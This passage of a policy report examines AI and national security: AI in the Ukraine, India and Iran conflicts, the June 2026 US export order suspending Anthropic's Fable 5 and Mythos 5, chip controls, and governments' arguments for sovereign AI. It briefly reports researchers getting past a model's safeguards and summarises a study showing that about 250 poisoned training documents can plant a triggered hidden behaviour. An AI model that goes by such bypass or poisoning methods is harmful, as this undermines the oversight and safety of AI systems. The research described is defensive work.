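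Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027. By then, defenders in countries with access to closed models will have had months to prepare, which will help if they can make repairs quickly enough. Other countries will get a powerful defensive tool at the same time as their potential attackers. States that already had skilled security teams will cope best, so a cyber lead of a few months could cause damage that outlasts the lead.

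### Ukraine, India and Iran

Evidence from wars is harder to interpret because armies keep their failures secret, manufacturers advertise their products' successes, and nobody can rerun a battle without AI to compare the results.

Ukraine has the longest experience of using AI in war. Its forces use software that puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map, which shortens the time between seeing a target and firing at it. Both Ukraine and Russia have also fitted some drones with software that can follow a target during the last part of the flight. Jamming the radio link between a drone and its pilot is one of the most common defences, so a drone that can finish the attack by itself is harder to stop.

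The advantage has not stayed with one side, because Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's methods. In 2024 Russia began to use large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, and Ukraine soon followed. The cable solved much the same problem as the AI software. Drones have made it very dangerous to move troops and vehicles near the front, but AI has not given either army a quick victory.

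Some of what looks like an AI advantage also depends on older technology. In *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, Gupta (2026) recalls that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships in Crimea. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate service there, so better targeting software would not have helped the attack.

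India used AI to help choose targets in its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, according to Gupta. The fighting lasted only four days, and India later acknowledged losing some fighter aircraft. This is too little evidence to judge what AI contributed, but AI did not prevent India from taking losses against a smaller opponent.

In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the American military used frontier AI more widely than in any earlier war. Gupta's article, an opinion piece about dependence on foreign technology, does not measure how much AI improved American targeting. The war is also a poor test of this, because the United States already had far better aircraft, satellites and intelligence, and would have expected to hit many more targets than Iran even without AI. An army that relies on commercial data centres also gives a weaker enemy more places to attack. Iran struck Amazon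 data centres in two Gulf states, and in March it named 18 technology companies as legitimate military targets.

AI may matter by speeding up decisions, even where it does not decide a battle. Experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues warned that it could leave leaders less time to decide and make war less politically damaging for them. A commander who receives a list of targets in minutes may feel pressure to approve it before the targets move. These effects would add to volatility if they made governments quicker to start or widen a war. So far the main evidence for them is expert opinion. None of these three conflicts shows how AI would affect nuclear forces.

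### Does AI help strong states or weak ones?

Richard Danzig's view that assimilation matters more than the technology fits Ukraine well. Ukraine entered the war with a smaller economy than Russia's and no frontier AI company. But its soldiers could tell engineers what had gone wrong, and small companies could quickly send back a modified drone. A richer army that takes years to approve a purchase would get less from the same software. Another expert whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed said that armed forces have "a visceral belief gap" more than a lack of information, meaning officers know about AI but have not used it enough to believe in it. War closes that gap quickly, though Russia's army has been learning too.

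In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) argues that smaller powers may be able to catch up with the leaders. (Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses.) Governments are spending more on defence, and putting more of that money into AI. A small country's AI companies could use defence contracts to grow and then sell civilian products too, as American technology companies did during the Cold War. Bego thinks smaller countries have a better chance of spreading AI through their economies and finding uses for it than of developing the most advanced AI, especially if investors lose patience with expensive frontier models and turn to cheaper ones.

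Bego cites an estimate that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion from venture capitalists between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Total private defence investment passed $48 billion in 2025. But much of this money went to American companies, and the largest American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in the same year. More defence spending everywhere does not by itself narrow the gap between states. Bego also leaves out how useful AI is in battle and what would happen if a company developed AGI, and describes the paper's conclusions as speculative. The paper makes a good case that more countries will have military AI industries, but a weaker one that they will match the American or Chinese armed forces.

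The answer also depends on the kind of fighting. Cheap drones may favour defenders, as Fearon expects AI in general to do, but they are less useful for controlling distant seas or airspace, which takes ships, aircraft, satellites and bases. Ukraine can train its software on a vast store of drone footage, while a rich army at peace has no similar data. But the United States has far more satellites, and it can influence which satellite images others see. Gupta reports that the American company Planet Labs agreed to withhold images of the war zone around Iran at the White House's request.

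In cyber conflict, shared models help weak states more with attack than with defence. AISI estimated in July that one long attempt to break into its simulated company network would cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for a closed American model of similar ability. To defend itself, a small state must find and repair flaws across every ministry, hospital and power station, often with old equipment and few specialists. AI could therefore give it a better chance of hurting a great power while leaving its own systems easier to attack.

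## Can a state be cut off from the AI it depends on?

Foreign access to Anthropic's models had already been delayed, but in June 2026 the US government ordered the company to keep all foreigners from using its two newest ones. According to the National Law Review, this was the first known time the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

### Eighteen days in June

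Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

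On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

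Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that before the US lifted the restrictions, Anthropic had to agree to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that his department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

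Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the US government to widen access for its partners, including those abroad. The government therefore still influenced who could use the model more useful to defenders after the legal restriction had ended.

### How an export law stopped an online service

Export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an American laboratory shows controlled technology to a French engineer in Boston, this legally counts as an export, known as a deemed export, and the laboratory may need a licence. This rule is why the June order applied to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

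Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence. The department can send one without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the letter relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

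Applying these powers to Anthropic's models was new in two ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if the software stayed where it was. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may have lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But even an order with a doubtful legal basis can cut off foreign users within hours if the company obeys.

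Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service may have a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these proves citizenship. Many requests also come through other companies' software. A bank's programming tool might send Anthropic requests from staff of a dozen nationalities, or from an automated program working for all of them. With a few months' notice, a company could probably ask its customers to prove their citizenship, so a later order might cut off foreigners while leaving Americans connected.

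In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis argues that the government based its order on nationality because of the law it used. In his view, officials wanted the model withdrawn for everyone but had no clear power to stop Americans from using an American product at home. They reportedly began by asking Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily. Christakis points out that nationality is still a poor guide to danger, because the order covered a French expert protecting a hospital but not an American criminal.

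### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Senior officials considered the problem serious, according to Politico's account, which Christakis relays. If people could get past the safeguards completely, anyone with an account could use the hacking capabilities that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. The government may also have acted because officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of this fear, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it.

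Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only capabilities that other public models also had. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all of them could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. It also argued that no company can make its safeguards perfect, so withdrawing models over such small failures would stop almost every new release. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through an open process set out in law.

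On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular method. It was testing its own product and preparing to sell shares to the public, but its evidence was specific, and the government published nothing comparable. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to drop the controls. According to Christakis, the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading.

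Deciding what rule a government should follow is harder. Hoefer describes one option in which a government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something they can't already get elsewhere, which would keep controls rare. In the other, the government restricts any model with a dangerous ability, which could cover almost every frontier model. Hoefer takes the second option seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. In June the United States had no published standard for choosing between the two options, so its allies could not tell which models they might lose access to next.

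Some people suspected the order was a punishment. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Whatever the motive, a bank in Seoul would have lost access because of an American dispute it had no say in.

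### Reactions abroad

The European Commission responded on Sunday 14 June. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). He also called the episode a further reason for Europe to strengthen its control over technology. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that European researchers mostly shared the alarm but disagreed about the remedy.

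Christakis collects blunter reactions from French politicians across the political spectrum. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony" of the United States. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could switch it off.

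Britain lost access with everyone else, even though its AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release and its government is one of Washington's closest partners. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* relayed a report in The Telegraph that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had asked for an exemption and that a source close to Trump put the chance at zero. The report depends on an unnamed source. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister confirmed only that Britain was in touch with the US government and watching the situation closely, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record.

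The minister also announced no change of policy. She said Britain was already investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities, and that sovereignty meant more than controlling models. But in July the House of Commons science committee warned that British scientists could lose important technologies "at a whim", as Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reported.

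Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did not blame anyone for the suspension, but thought it would be wrong not to learn from it. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, according to *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026). He connected the suspension to Canada's wider effort to depend less on the United States, which buys more than 70% of Canada's exports.

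The order came ten days after Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the South Korean government's internet security agency had joined Project Glasswing. Shin (2026) reported in *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership* that they had received credentials but had not yet started using the model. The science ministry said it was calmly establishing the facts, but Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential adviser on AI, warned that it could happen again at any time. In August, after taking a minister-level post overseeing AI strategy, he repeated the warning and argued that South Korea must keep the ability to build frontier models, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026).

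A column in the Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, compared the order with the 2019 American controls on the Chinese company Huawei, which companies in allied countries had to help enforce. In 2026 South Korea was among the countries that lost access.

India first tried diplomacy. In late June, S. Krishnan, the senior official in its IT ministry, said the Americans had offered an assurance at a technology summit in Washington, which he described as an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (South Asian Herald, 2026). This would protect India from a repeat of the Fable 5 suspension if Washington kept its word. But it did not help India get Mythos 5, because it applied only after access had been provided.

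By early July, India's IT ministry was checking important government software with other models. Krishnan estimated that these had 60–70% of Mythos's ability, though there is no agreed scale for such a comparison. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Ojasvi Gupta, 2026) reported that Washington was still restricting Mythos 5, while Anthropic and Lutnick said that it had lifted the controls. Either way, India did not have the model. Some Indian companies were also considering Chinese open-weight models, so an American order meant to protect national security may have helped Chinese developers win customers.

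### How much did anyone lose?

Christakis argues that the suspension was not a kill switch aimed at Europe, because it affected Americans just as much. That describes the first two weeks well, but when access to Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June, American organisations got it first. A state that depends on American AI can therefore wait longer than American organisations to regain access, even if the order was not aimed at it.

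The losses were probably small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, and any that had could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. The 18-day suspension shows how quickly the US government can withdraw a model worldwide, but it reveals little about what a longer or wider one would do. An order covering all of a company's models could halt work at tax offices, hospitals and factories that had used them for years. Jonas Geiping, a researcher quoted by The Decoder, points out that such a shutdown during a diplomatic dispute could seriously damage Europe's economy as well as its defences.

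The damage would also depend on timing. Losing a model for 18 days in peacetime is mainly a problem of inequality, because some states have access and others do not. A government that lost the software its army used to choose targets could become much weaker overnight. Fear of this could affect its decisions in a crisis even if the supplier never cut it off, which would add to volatility.

### Chips

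Denying a state new chips usually works more slowly than cutting off its access to a hosted model, which can stop within minutes, because the chips it already owns keep running. Suppose a state has 2% of the world's AI computing power and can buy no more chips. If the world total doubled every year, its share would fall to 1% after one year and 0.25% after three. It could keep running its existing services, but training or running the newest models would become increasingly hard.

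The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 it blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Critics of the June 2026 order found it strange given this history. Ball complained that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China but keep Britain from using the best American models.

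Friendly and neutral countries have also faced changing rules. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would scrap it, and formally did so in November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced new restrictions.

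Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Recommendation systems for online shops and social networks are exempt. The rule brings chip controls closer to the order against Anthropic, because it regulates what people can do with a computer from abroad as well as where the computer goes.

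The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except American companies that meet reporting requirements. The stated reason is that chips might be diverted to forbidden buyers, and the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade records suggests that this risk is real. But a Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor now needs permission from Washington that a qualifying American competitor does not. The rule could therefore increase the share of the region's computing power that American companies own. The US government also warned that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

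### Requests and company decisions

A government can also limit access without an order. In June, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI called the restriction a "short-term step", according to Mondaq. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the arrangement was not "quite the process that we think is optimal", Sobhan reported. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for companies to show advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

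A government's request to a company can be harder for other states to oppose than an order. Anthropic's customer could challenge the June order in court, and Brussels could complain that it discriminated by nationality. Those objections were harder to make against OpenAI, which had formally made its own decision and also kept most Americans waiting. But companies may find such requests hard to refuse when they know the government can issue an order instead. Planet Labs similarly withheld satellite images of the war with Iran at the White House's request.

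Sometimes a company denies a service on its own initiative. The best-known case involves SpaceX's Starlink network off Crimea in 2022, though accounts differ. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk first reported that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast while Ukrainian sea drones were on their way to attack Russian ships. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account. Nishtha Gupta describes a decision not to activate the service, which is closer to Musk's version.

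The difference matters because withdrawing a service in the middle of an attack is worse than declining to extend it. Musk has also said that, because of American sanctions on Crimea, he would have needed the US government's approval to extend service there. If so, the company's decision resulted partly from US policy. In either version, Ukraine depended on a foreign businessman during a military operation and could not make him help.

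A government's options depend on whether a state or a company cuts it off. If the United States imposes an export control, the government can negotiate with Washington by offering concessions or threatening trade measures of its own. When a company refuses to supply it, the government is only a customer, and may find that no other supplier offers the same thing. It could ask Washington to put pressure on the company, but it would then depend on the American state instead.

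The United States has far more power over its own AI companies than other states do. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and OpenAI stepped in within hours. Anthropic had lawyers and could turn to American courts, one of which temporarily blocked the government's action. Nishtha Gupta notes that a foreign army using Anthropic's models would have had none of these protections. It would also have lacked the Pentagon's power to punish a supplier.

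## Why do governments call a lack of domestic AI a security risk?

The fear that a supplier might refuse to serve them is only one of at least six reasons governments give for wanting domestic AI. Depending on the reason, a state might need its own model, its own data centres, or only a few hundred people who understand AI. Politicians often combine the reasons under the word "sovereignty", which can make an expensive programme look better justified than it is.

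### A supplier could refuse

The most common argument has four premises: a state relies on foreign AI for something important, a foreign government or company can withdraw that AI or attach conditions to it, that government or company might one day want to do so, and the state could not find a replacement in time.

In *Davos 2026*, Canadian Prime Minister Carney (2026) argued that great powers had begun to use economic integration as a weapon, and that a middle power negotiating alone with a much stronger state has to accept what it gets. He made this general argument in January, five months before the United States suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He wanted democracies to work together on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". (Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest cloud data centres.) President Emmanuel Macron of France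 has said more bluntly that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage" (quoted by Chatham House).

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a package on technological sovereignty on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order. According to the Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the EU relies on outside suppliers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of the technologies that keep hospitals running and energy grids stable.

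South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, expects governments to tighten their control of frontier models. "They're almost like nuclear weapons," he said in July, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*. He also thinks China may stop publishing its best models. His ministry wants to fund a Korean frontier model to keep the country from becoming subordinate to others, The Korea Herald reported.

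But a state can protect itself against refusal without training a model, by downloading an open-weight one and running it in a data centre it controls. Danylo Tsvok, the chief AI officer of Ukraine's digital ministry, told 24 Kanal that the government does this with some foreign models and designs its systems so that it can quickly replace one model with another. A downloaded model will gradually fall behind the frontier, but nobody can switch it off. The risk of refusal is therefore mainly a reason for a state to have its own data centres. It is a reason to have a domestic model only if Bae is right that good open-weight models will become scarce, or if the state needs a frontier model even in an emergency.

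### Foreign law could reach a state's data

A supplier might keep the service running but hand over the customer's data to a foreign government. This matters if the data are sensitive and the supplier can read them and has to obey that government. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities order American companies to produce data stored anywhere in the world, so moving a ministry's files from Virginia to Frankfurt does not protect them if an American company still holds them.

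The EU is heavily exposed to this risk. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law, three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Chatham House reports that in November 2025 a Canadian government white paper raised a similar concern about data stored in Canada. According to Propp's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Dutch government went further and blocked an American takeover of the company that operates its national ID system, citing the CLOUD Act.

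The Commission's proposal would create four levels of protection for government cloud contracts. Each level adds to the requirements of the one before.

| Level | Main requirement | Share of public contracts (Commission estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU-based company, possibly with a foreign parent, stores the data in the EU | about 70% |
| 2 | The provider shows that foreign states cannot reach the data or stop the service | about 20% |
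| 3 | No foreign state or company controls the provider | under 10% |
| 4 | No foreign state controls the provider's components and products | about 1% |

By these figures, the Commission thinks about a tenth of public contracts need a provider free of foreign control. The 70% at level 1 would have no guarantee against a shutdown. The scheme is mainly for defence, policing, border control and similar work, so some of the hospitals von der Leyen mentioned might get little protection from it. Governments could also make exceptions where no adequate alternative exists. In 2023 French courts and France's data protection authority accepted that only Microsoft could run the country's store of health data, though France has since decided to move it to a French provider.

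European ownership would not end foreign access either. Propp points out that Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can also order companies to produce evidence held abroad. Canadian prosecutors have ordered OVH, a French cloud company, to supply data, and OVH acknowledges that it complies with the CLOUD Act. A foreign intelligence agency might also break into a European company's servers.

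This argument supports owning data centres and having domestic companies that can operate them, but not owning a model, because a ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on an isolated server sends no data to China.

### Soldiers and spies need control

Armed forces need systems that work in a war that the supplier may oppose. They also want to keep their requests to an AI model secret and to be confident that the model has no hidden faults. A closed model on a foreign company's servers meets none of these requirements.

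Ukraine has good reason to worry about relying on foreign AI. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week, and the American company Maxar suspended Ukraine's access to some satellite images. A year later, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Tsvok said Ukraine was building a national language model and its own computing infrastructure so that critical systems, including defence, could operate "autonomously under any conditions".

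Israel learned a similar lesson in 1967, when President Charles de Gaulle imposed an arms embargo just before the Six-Day War. France had been Israel's main supplier of combat aircraft, and Israel later built its own fighters. Chatham House describes Israel's approach to sovereign AI as highly focused on security, with investment in military robots and autonomous warfare. Yet in September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Many people would want a company to refuse to help with mass surveillance, but a defence ministry is likely to see such a refusal as a reason to find another supplier or build its own system.

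The military argument clearly supports having data centres under the state's control and models that the army can run without an internet connection. It is less clear whether the army also needs to train the models itself. Engineers who have a model's parameters can test it for as long as they like, but nobody can yet interpret the parameters well enough to prove that the model contains nothing hidden.

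Training a model domestically would not remove this danger. In 2025 Britain's AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, almost regardless of its size. The behaviour they planted was harmless (a secret phrase made the model produce nonsense), but an enemy might plant something worse by putting documents on the web. A state could reduce this risk by training its own model on carefully chosen data. That is probably the best security argument for owning a model, though it applies to only a few systems; software that helps a drone follow a tank, for example, does not need a frontier model.

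### Someone has to judge the threat

A government without its own experts has to rely on foreign companies or governments to tell it how dangerous a new model is. Companies may exaggerate a model's abilities in order to attract customers, or play down the risks to avoid regulation, and another government may share only information that serves its own interests.

Britain makes this argument most clearly. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), an April speech to a defence think tank, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, pointed out that AISI had tested and verified Anthropic's claims about Mythos. According to the UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025*, AISI is the world's largest government team working on AI security. South Korea's Bae also links domestic expertise to defence against hackers. He plans to adapt existing models with security data so they can find weaknesses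 in government software.

On this argument, a government needs skilled people and enough computing power for their tests, but not a domestic frontier model. AISI has become influential without one, though even excellent experts need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. The premises of this argument are still the hardest to dispute, because every government will have to make decisions about AI, whoever builds it.

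### A seat at the table

States will bargain over safety standards, chip supplies and access to models, and a state that has nothing the others need may have no say in the result. "If we're not at the table, we're on the menu," Carney warned. Kendall wanted Britain to become an "indispensable partner", and the European Commission wants to lead in setting standards for important technologies.

Owning a model gives a country little bargaining power unless other countries want to use it, so a model a year behind the frontier would be of little help. The Netherlands has far more influence through ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use. Britain has the chip designer Arm and the AI Security Institute (AISI). A country could also offer cheap electricity or unusual data.

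But a state that has something valuable can also come under pressure from other states. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, after strong American lobbying. South Korea lost access to Anthropic's models in June along with everyone else, even though American AI companies depend on Korean memory chips. Being indispensable to one part of the industry gives a state bargaining power, but using it can be risky. A Korean threat to withhold memory chips would endanger an alliance that protects the country from North Korea.

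### Less growth, less power

The broadest argument is that AI will drive economic growth, and that countries that grow slowly will eventually be unable to afford strong armed forces. Kendall called AI "the engine of economic power and hard power". Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025, expected AI to be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security by 2029 if progress continued. He wanted Britain to have companies at the frontier and to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker".

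Other governments put growth or public services first. Chatham House describes Canada's compute strategy as a response to high costs and limited domestic capacity. The strategy includes public supercomputers and a fund to help companies pay for computing. Japan hopes that AI will make up for its shrinking workforce. Indian officials stress healthcare, farming and the country's many languages, though the government also promised that the IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, would secure India's technological sovereignty. The mission pays for shared chips, Indian models, public datasets and training.

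Growth matters for security, but that doesn't mean a state has to own the technology. Ding's history of industrial revolutions suggests that spreading a technology widely matters more than inventing it. Much of Clifford's plan, which cites Ding's book, is about adoption. The case for national champions also depends on most of the profits going to whoever builds the models. If competition keeps prices low, customers will get most of the benefit, as they did with electricity. The growth argument therefore supports putting skilled people and reliable access ahead of domestic models.

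British policy has moved between these aims. Clifford wanted national champions at the frontier of AI. Five months later, the National Security Strategy accepted that complete independence in AI would not always be possible and proposed a "baseline" of sovereign capability. The government plans to expand its own computing power at least twentyfold by 2030 so that it can quickly redirect chips to national priorities, but it expects this to remain the smallest part of the country's total. In April 2026 Kendall launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund for British companies, while promising to keep using the best foreign technology.

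### American fears

The United States and China make the same arguments, though they have far more AI of their own. The American government regards technological leadership as essential to national security. Chatham House summarises the American approach as building critical infrastructure at home, selling AI to trusted allies and keeping advanced chips from countries the government distrusts.

American officials fear that China will take the lead in AI and use it to gain a military or economic advantage that the United States cannot reverse. This fear assumes that a short lead can become a lasting one, which the American lead of several months has not done so far. But a government that takes that possibility seriously cannot assume that future leads will also fail to last.

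The United States also depends on Taiwan, which makes nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026). The US government expects Taiwan to remain willing to sell, but fears that a Chinese blockade or invasion would stop deliveries, leaving American companies unable to expand as planned or replace failed chips.

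Since 2022 the US government has subsidised domestic chip factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona. This reduces American dependence on Taiwan, but Taiwan may worry that it also gives Americans less reason to defend the island. US export controls, which are meant to preserve the American lead, may also slightly weaken one deterrent to war. They prevent China from buying most of the best chips made in Taiwan, so China would lose less if the factories there stopped working.

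### China's case for self-reliance

The United States already refuses to sell China some technology. In 2018 it banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had violated the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE had to stop its main operations within weeks. President Trump lifted the ban that summer after the company agreed to pay $1 billion. The United States then imposed restrictions on Huawei in 2019 and wider controls on AI chips in 2022. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI, including chips and basic software.

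Chinese officials have also warned of hidden faults in foreign chips. In July 2025, soon after Washington reversed its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the chip's alleged security risks. Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden means of control. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, even though domestic chips were scarce. They may have used the security warning to help Huawei as well as to protect the country.

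The Chinese Communist Party also wants to control the content of AI models' answers, a motive that democracies mostly lack. Chatham House lists regime stability among the aims of the party's AI policy. A foreign chatbot whose answers cover the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre threatens the party, even if it doesn't endanger the country.

China has much stronger reasons than Europe or Canada to expect foreign suppliers to refuse to sell to it, so buying slower, more expensive domestic chips may be sensible. But its progress towards self-reliance also alarms Washington, partly because export controls lose their force once China no longer needs American chips. The result is a security dilemma, in which American controls and Chinese chip-making each give the other side a reason to go further.

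### How likely is refusal by an ally?

Allies have withheld important supplies before, as France did with its embargo on Israel. The United States stopped arms sales to Turkey, a NATO member, from 1975 to 1978 after Turkey invaded Cyprus. In 2025, American sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court cut them off from Visa, Mastercard and Amazon. Propp thinks these sanctions did much to convince Europeans that they could not rely on American cloud companies.

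Most of these cases arose from a dispute over something specific the customer had done, and several ended within a few years or even days. The United States is not known to have deliberately cut an allied country off from all cloud or AI services. Doing so would be very expensive for American companies, which have most of the European market, and customers elsewhere would start looking for other suppliers. Carney expects allies to diversify even under milder pressure, when a great power keeps trying to profit from their dependence.

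A threat to withdraw one important service is more plausible, because the supplier loses nothing if the other side gives in. Trump has already created a serious dispute with Europe by pressing Denmark, a NATO ally, to give up Greenland. American companies might not be able to protect their customers in such a dispute. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. Amazon Web Services and Palantir have assured Britain of their independence, but an interviewee told PoliticsHome that it was unclear whether American companies could refuse a government order to cut Britain off.

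Even a small risk of a cut-off can justify paying for a backup. If the chance of a serious cut-off is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 18%. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country €100 billion and a backup would prevent half of that loss. The backup would then be worth up to €1 billion a year (2% of €50 billion). If the annual chance were 0.2%, the backup would be worth only up to €100 million a year. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so reasonable governments can disagree about how much to spend. A backup also makes threatening a cut-off less useful to the supplier, which may make such threats less likely.

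The EU can also disrupt other countries' access to technology, as Europeans fear Washington could do to them. After the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended its services to the company in July 2025. It restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. Indian companies therefore have to consider European law as well as American law when they buy American software.

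### Who profits from the fear?

Companies that sell sovereign AI have an interest in making the risk look large. OVHcloud has estimated that it needs European governments to reserve 15% of their cloud purchases for local companies to reach a competitive size. The British start-up Cosine is building a model called Lumen Sovereign with backing from the government's Sovereign AI programme. Cosine's *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026) claims that dependence on foreign models creates "unacceptable risks to security and sovereignty". BT, HSBC and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems have joined the project, according to City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*.

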